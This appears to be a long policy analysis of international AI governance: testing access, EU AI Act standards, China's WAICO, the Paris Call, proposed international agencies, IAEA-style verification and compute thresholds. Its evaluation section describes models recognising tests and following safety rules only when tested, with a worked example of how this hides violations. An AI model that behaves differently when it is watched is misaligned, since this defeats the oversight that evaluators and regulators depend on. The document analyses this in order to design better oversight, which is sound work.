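In the United States, this access depends on voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order in June 2026 set up a separate voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only a consultative role. They could not tell whether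 the new access would connect to CAISI's testing. If it does not, early access under the order will go to a different part of the government from the one with experience evaluating models.

Voluntary access also creates a conflict of interest. An institute may worry that if it publishes a damaging result, the company will be less helpful next time, much as the IAEA has to worry about losing access to Iran's sites. No public evidence shows that an institute has softened a result for this reason. The worry would be weaker if companies were legally required to give testers access.

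Measurement would remain a problem even with better access. In its report for the United Nations, the Panel calls evaluation "critically underdeveloped" and argues that testers should examine the whole system people use, including its tools and users, not just the model. The Panel also warns that leading models are getting better at recognizing tests, which can make test results misleading.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2 percent of real tasks. A tester who runs about 150 realistic trials has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. If the model recognizes 80 percent of trials as tests and follows the rule in those, the violation rate in testing falls to 0.4 percent. The tester then needs about 750 trials for the same chance, and the measured rate will still be about a fifth of the true one. If the model recognizes every test, more trials will not reveal any violations.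 A nuclear inspector's task is easier in this respect because plutonium does not behave differently when it is measured.

### Standards that arrived late

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint committee. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organization should manage its AI work, such as by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. But the standard doesn't limit what a model may do, so a company can be certified by a private auditor and still release a dangerous model.

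The EU has gone further by making technical standards part of a binding law. The AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. One requirement is an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells hiring software cannot tell from that word how many qualified applicants its system may wrongly reject. The Act leaves it to technical standards to supply such details, just as the IAEA and its advisers had to put numbers on "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement.

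In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and their joint committee on AI approved its first standard only in the summer of 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU then postponed them by adopting the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws.

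| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The case for the delay is that without it, companies would have had to guess what the law required and might have had to redo the work once the standards came out. Small companies, unlike large ones, often can't pay lawyers and engineers to do this. Several national authorities were also not ready to enforce the rules, and auditors had no agreed tests to apply.

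Opponents of the delay reply that companies can comply without the standards, because the Act lets them show compliance by other means. In the meantime, job applicants rejected by faulty software lose the protection the law had promised them. The delay also has a lasting effect, because most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A vendor now has 16 more months to sell hiring software that may never have to comply in its current form. Many of the people who write the standards also work for companies that the rules will cover. This is a problem even if they acted in good faith, because their employers gained from the delay.

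The Commission first proposed that the duties start some months after the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead. That was the better choice, because if late standards automatically postponed the law, committee members who disliked it would have had a reason to work slowly.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models follow a different timetable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to such a model, evaluate it and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore both verify compliance and enforce the rules, but only for models on the EU market, and its verification depends on the same immature tests.

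### China's new organization

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's report mentions no power to inspect companies, set binding rules or punish violations.

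Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table". Experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened a week later noted that the signatories included no Western countries and few African ones, and described the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments. Some of them thought that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

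Those experts met under the auspices of an American think tank, and any organization has little to show in its first week. Still, WAICO begins with promises of benefits and no visible oversight, while most inspectorates have won support in the opposite order. If members come to value its training or computing power, China could later make access conditional on following safety rules, though nothing in the announcements suggests that it plans to.

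### The missing function

International monitoring of AI is limited. The OECD gathers news reports of AI incidents, so it misses those that journalists don't hear about. It also runs a voluntary framework in which companies describe their own safety practices. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues complained that outsiders can see little of how AI companies manage risk beyond what the companies publish.

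International verification of AI doesn't exist. An institute's test may show that a model can help design a cyberattack, but no international rule defines how much help is too much, so the testers have no commitment to check the result against. More staff or earlier access to models would improve their research but wouldn't turn it into verification.

AI companies come closest to combining all the functions. They study the risks of their own models, write the safety frameworks that limit those models, monitor how people use them, and decide whether a new model stays within the limits. The Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, which shows that the frameworks have some effect. But a company that judges its own product against its own rule has a stronger conflict of interest than the World Bank had when it ranked China,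 because a finding against the product directly reduces the company's sales.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's proposal

Two initiatives in November 2026 addressed this gap. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to agree on a framework for managing AI risks.

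| | Paris Call | Guterres's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Declaration by governments and companies | Request to UN member states |
| Testing | A common evaluation framework, with outside tests of models "where appropriate" | Independent ways to evaluate powerful systems |
| Incident-sharing | Timely information on serious incidents, and a study of whether a new mechanism would help | More openness about serious incidents and near misses |
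| Verification | National authorities oversee compliance with the standards they set or recognize | Independent, credible oversight by a body he did not specify |
| Deadline | None | Within a year |

Sources differ on who signed the declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks.

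The declaration contains some concrete promises. Developers will disclose known risks and build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them, which would make tests easier to compare. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

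The declaration is weaker on outside checks. One passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under national authorities, with independent evaluation. But the passage on developers promises support for independent evaluators only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits no outside testers today could argue that it doesn't need to change anything. The declaration lists verification among its urgent priorities but sets up no procedure for it. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

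UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for independent oversight and independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But Guterres did not propose a rule for inspectors to apply, or suggest who would test the models or how the testers would get access to them.

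The Bridgetown summit came closer to a bargain than the Paris meeting did. Its participants asked for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, and for shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. They did not make either request conditional on the other.

The political conditions are poor. In September, President Trump brought together leading AI executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so a successor will have to take up the proposal. The consultations for the second Dialogue are the obvious place to begin, but their mandate is to find common understandings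 on priorities, and governments would have to widen it before negotiating a testing regime there.

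## Whether an international AI agency should combine functions

If governments take up Guterres's call for independent oversight of AI, they will have to decide how many functions to give one body. Two years earlier, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by his High-level Advisory Body on AI, listed six functions for a possible agency, from writing safety standards to verifying compliance and promoting peaceful uses. But it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. It also named developments that could justify such an agency, including the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control. The UN Panel's July 2026 warning about highly autonomous systems made that prospect seem less remote.

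Other writers have gone further and sketched designs. Ho and colleagues divide eight functions among four institutions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that certifies countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) pairs an inspectorate with an agreement on computer chips. The legal scholar Jianyun Huang argues for a broad treaty organization in *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), on Völkerrechtsblog.

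| Proposal | What the main body would do | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | Scientific assessment, safety research and access to AI |
| Trager and colleagues | Set standards and certify countries | Most oversight of companies, and all trade penalties |
| Belfield | Set standards, inspect, share benefits | Restrictions on chips |
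| Huang | Set standards, monitor compliance, transfer technology, share computing power | Military AI |

Huang's proposed body shares its name with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China launched in July 2026, but the two are different. Huang's version could make and enforce binding decisions, while no such power appears in the announcements about China's organization.

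### Standards, assistance and monitoring

Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would write standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor the results. These functions can support one another, as they do in aviation, where ICAO's audits show which countries need help. But help matters most to countries that fall short because they lack money or expertise, and the countries that build the most advanced AI have plenty of both. A government that ignores a safety standard to keep its companies ahead won't start complying because an agency offers training. To get such countries to take part, Ho and colleagues suggest offering AI technology or computing power only to participants, or refusing AI imports from countries without certification.

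Ho and colleagues would keep scientific assessment in a separate Commission on Frontier AI, with "a clear buffer" between its experts and policymakers. Governments nominate the IPCC's experts, but mature climate science helps protect the IPCC from political pressure. The IPCC assessment cited in the paper drew on 14,000 papers. AI has no equally mature science to protect a commission whose experts were nominated by governments. The UN's Panel now has much of this separation, but separation does not fill gaps in the research. Ho and colleagues therefore think a commission could sensibly also run its own safety research, which would give it more to assess.

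One drawback is that an international laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, where some may do more good. The concern is reasonable, although five of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, and both companies had an interest in keeping their safety researchers.

### Trade and chips as incentives

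Trager and colleagues concentrate on enforcement. They propose an International AI Organization that would check whether each country has put minimum standards into law and can enforce them, and would certify those that pass. National regulators would inspect the companies, though a small country could ask the organization to do it. Governments would refuse to import goods made using AI developed in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

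In the stronger version of the plan, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law to earn certification. A country that broke the rules would then face the restrictions unless governments agreed otherwise, whereas governments usually have to agree before they can punish a country for breaking an international rule.

The threat works only if large markets take part and customs officers can recognize the forbidden goods. An engineer can download a model from an uncertified country, use it to design a pump and then delete the model, and the pump will show no trace of it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

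Belfield's proposal relies more on hardware. An International AI Agency would set standards and eventually inspect companies and data centres itself. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the threat of losing access for long. The supply is also easy to monitor, because many steps in making advanced chips each depend on one to three companies, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

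All this assumes that better models will keep requiring much more computing power. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 had in 2019. Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, which would need a data centre using as much electricity as a city of a million people. Belfield conceded that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could train powerful models with far less computation, or on chips scattered across many sites. Restricting chips also gives the excluded countries a reason to look for such methods.

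Both plans put the least pressure on the countries that matter most, the United States and China. A ban on American AI might hurt the countries that imposed it more than it hurt the United States, which also controls much of the chip supply. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. When Belfield wrote, American export controls already blocked China from buying the most advanced chips, so an agreement would have offered a way to regain access. But China would have to accept inspections designed by its rivals, and it could make its own chips instead.

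The chip agreement would have more influence over countries that import many chips and build few, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That influence could still be useful, because companies would find it harder to escape regulation by moving their data centres.

### Sharing technology without spreading danger

To attract members, Huang proposes a technology transfer fund financed by richer members and a pool of computing power shared by all. Governments would first agree on a general convention and add more demanding protocols later, as they did to protect the ozone layer. A facility for testing advanced models would have its own protocol.

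The benefits might attract countries that have little reason to accept oversight for its own sake. But Huang does not say that a country would lose the benefits if it broke the rules, and without that condition it would receive them for joining, whether or not it complied. Separate protocols could make the problem worse, because a government might sign the one on computing power and decline the one on monitoring. The remedy is to make access to the shared computers depend on accepting the tests.

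The richest members have a less obvious reason to pay. Huang wants countries to have equal standing in the main assemblies, so that poorer ones have a real say. The United States, which objects even to the UN's Panel, would be funding an organization in which other countries could outvote it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization they propose could reserve board seats for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA does, but reserved seats would reduce the equality that makes Huang's proposal attractive to everyone else.

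Shared technology can also be dangerous. Ho and colleagues, who propose a separate body to spread access to AI, warn that a model that can protect power grids from hackers may also be good at attacking the grids. They suggest that the body admit only countries that have accepted safety rules, or exclude those likely to use AI for hostile purposes.

The risk depends partly on how the agency shares an AI model with its members. If members use the model on the agency's computers, the agency can watch for misuse and cut off a country that breaks the rules. If the agency gives them the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, they can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the agency cannot take it back. Access through the agency's computers is like a supply of nuclear fuel, which the supplier can stop, while a copy of the weights is like training in how to make the fuel. Access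 through the agency's computers is safer, but it leaves members dependent on the agency, and governments that want their own AI industry may not be willing to accept inspections in return.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Belfield and Huang both use the IAEA as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports that many writers think the IAEA is a poor model. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than international institutions can. Governments also have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI said that the IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and that it expected AI weapons to be neither.

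Belfield answers the objection that inspectors cannot see software by pointing to the data centres where companies train it. This answer works well for rules about training but poorly for rules about use because, as Belfield accepts, a finished model is intangible. An inspector who finds an illegal training run can stop it, but inspecting the data centre will not recover a finished model that someone has already copied. Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

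Belfield also argues that leading governments already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing will show how serious the threat is. But governments can agree about a danger and still want different things. Trager and colleagues note that the established nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to run. In AI, leading countries may see inspections as a chance to learn a rival's secrets.

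There is some historical support for this concern. According to one analysis in the review of the nuclear analogy, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve an American lead. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

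Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments judge the IAEA remarkably successful, in reply to critics who call it a failure. The agency has since lost track of Iran's enriched uranium because its inspectors lacked access. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble with a government that shut it out.

The review defends the analogy differently, arguing that nuclear history can provide useful concepts, show which mistakes to avoid and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, even if the two technologies have little in common. These are fair reasons to study the IAEA, but they don't give governments a reason to create a similar agency for AI.

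### Which inspection tools suit AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which of the IAEA's working methods might suit AI, but not whether to copy the agency itself. Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether countries are keeping their nuclear commitments, and looked for an equivalent of each for AI models and for computing hardware. Krawec assessed how feasible each equivalent was by how difficult the technology is, whether several governments would need to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. The results are one researcher's judgment and don't come from trials.

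Krawec discusses three of the tools at length.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting | Company reports on misuse, outside audits and safety tests | Medium | Companies have to be willing |
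| Itemized list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the chips and other equipment in a data centre | Low | No international body can demand it |

The IAEA's database automatically gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and updates twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts correct the labels and discard what they don't need, which takes each of them five minutes to an hour a day. An independent group with enough money could do something similar for AI.

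But the tools that are easiest to transfer give the weakest evidence. IAEA analysts compare open sources with what governments have declared and what inspectors have found. Analysts using an AI database would have few declarations and no inspection findings to compare with news reports, so the database would help with monitoring but would seldom be enough to determine whether a company had kept a promise. For this reason, Krawec recommends combining open sources, voluntary reports and outside checks, and points out that verification also needs formal standards, which AI largely lacks.

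The equipment list would give stronger evidence. Inspectors could account for chips as they do for plutonium, but more accurately, because they can count chips exactly. A shortfall would mean that some chips had gone elsewhere.

Even a complete count of the chips would not show that the company had obeyed the rules, because it could train a forbidden model without moving any of them. A government, by contrast, has to remove plutonium from a power plant to make a bomb from it. Inspectors would therefore also need to know how the company used its chips. One idea Belfield describes is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was working on. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors could not tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

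### Rules that go out of date

Many proposals apply stricter rules to a model if its training takes more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to define but soon needs changing. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example in 2023. A year later Belfield described 10²⁶, a hundred times as many, as the emerging standard.

Better methods can also make the threshold too high. Say the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a dangerous model takes 3 × 10²⁶ to train. If a company discovers a method ten times as efficient, it can train an equally dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and avoid the stricter rules. The people who set the threshold would need to know about the discovery, but the company has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

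Trager and colleagues suggest a way around this. If regulators know how much computation went into a model and how well it scores on tests, they can estimate how efficient the company's methods are without learning what the methods are. This is a strong argument for linking model testers with the people who write the standards. When testers see small models doing what only large ones used to do, they can warn the standards writers that the threshold is too high.

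Putting testers and standard-writers in one organization might give earlier warning that a threshold needs changing, but the warning achieves little if every member government must then ratify the new number. Under the ozone treaty, two-thirds of the parties can tighten a limit for everyone, and the scientists who advise them work on a separate panel. An AI treaty could also avoid having every government ratify each change by stating the threshold's purpose and letting a technical committee change the number. Governments would give up some control, and the committee would need protection from companies that wanted a higher threshold.

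### Testing models for research and for compliance

The hardest decision is whether to combine evaluation research, which finds out what models can do, with compliance verification, which would judge whether a company has broken a rule. The main reason to combine them is that both involve testing the same models.

A single body would make better use of scarce expertise. Few people know how to test an advanced model, and two organizations would compete to hire them. Researchers who had learned how models recognize tests could help inspectors design more realistic tests. Companies might also prefer a single body. Belfield notes that companies don't want to give the same information to several institutes or arrange access differently for each.

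A combined body could do a lot without holding copies of the newest models, which would make it a less attractive target for thieves. Ho and colleagues point out that testers can do much of their work by sending questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. Research into a model's inner workings does require the weights, but older models may be good enough for that.

Companies might be less candid with a combined body. A company may tell researchers about an embarrassing weakness because it wants help fixing it, but it has less reason to do so if those researchers can also report it for breaking a rule. The size of this effect is unknown because AI companies have never faced an international inspectorate.

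In a hypothetical case, a company knows of ten serious weaknesses in a new model. It tells a separate research institute about six, and the institute's experts find half of the other four, so they know of eight. The company tells a separate inspectorate nothing, and the inspectorate, which has less expertise, finds three. If one body did both jobs, the company would disclose only two weaknesses and the combined staff would find half of the other eight. They would then know of six, which is more than the separate inspectorate but fewer than the separate institute.

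| Arrangement | Weaknesses known to researchers | Weaknesses known to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies that share nothing | 8 | 3 |
| One body | 6 | 6 |
| Separate bodies that share testing methods only | 8 | 5 |

With these numbers, separate bodies are better for finding and fixing weaknesses, and a single body is better for judging compliance. In the last row, the institute teaches the inspectors its methods but does not pass on what the company told it in confidence. The inspectors then find half of the ten weaknesses by themselves, and the researchers lose nothing. This arrangement seems best while disclosure is voluntary, provided companies trust the institute to keep their secrets.

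The IAEA's experience suggests that confidentiality rules can help. After its inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme, the agency began to use information from national intelligence services. It let only a few staff see this information, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who argue that these measures led governments to share more. But those governments were sharing information about other countries, while an AI company would be giving evidence against itself. Confidentiality rules would not protect the company from the inspectors who received that evidence.

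Researchers want to publish their test questions so that others can repeat the work, but inspectors have to keep theirs secret, or a company could train its model to pass. A combined body could publish some questions and hold back others, but it would have to resist pressure from scientists to release the rest. It might also be slow to admit that a test was flawed if it had already used it to find a company in breach.

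A legal duty to disclose known weaknesses would change the comparison. If the company in the example had to report six of its ten weaknesses to whoever asked, a combined body would find half of the other four, so it would know of eight, as many as the separate institute. The combined body would then be the better choice, as long as hiding a weakness carried a harsher penalty than having one. Inspectors would also need a way to show that the company had known about the weakness, for example by reading its internal test records.
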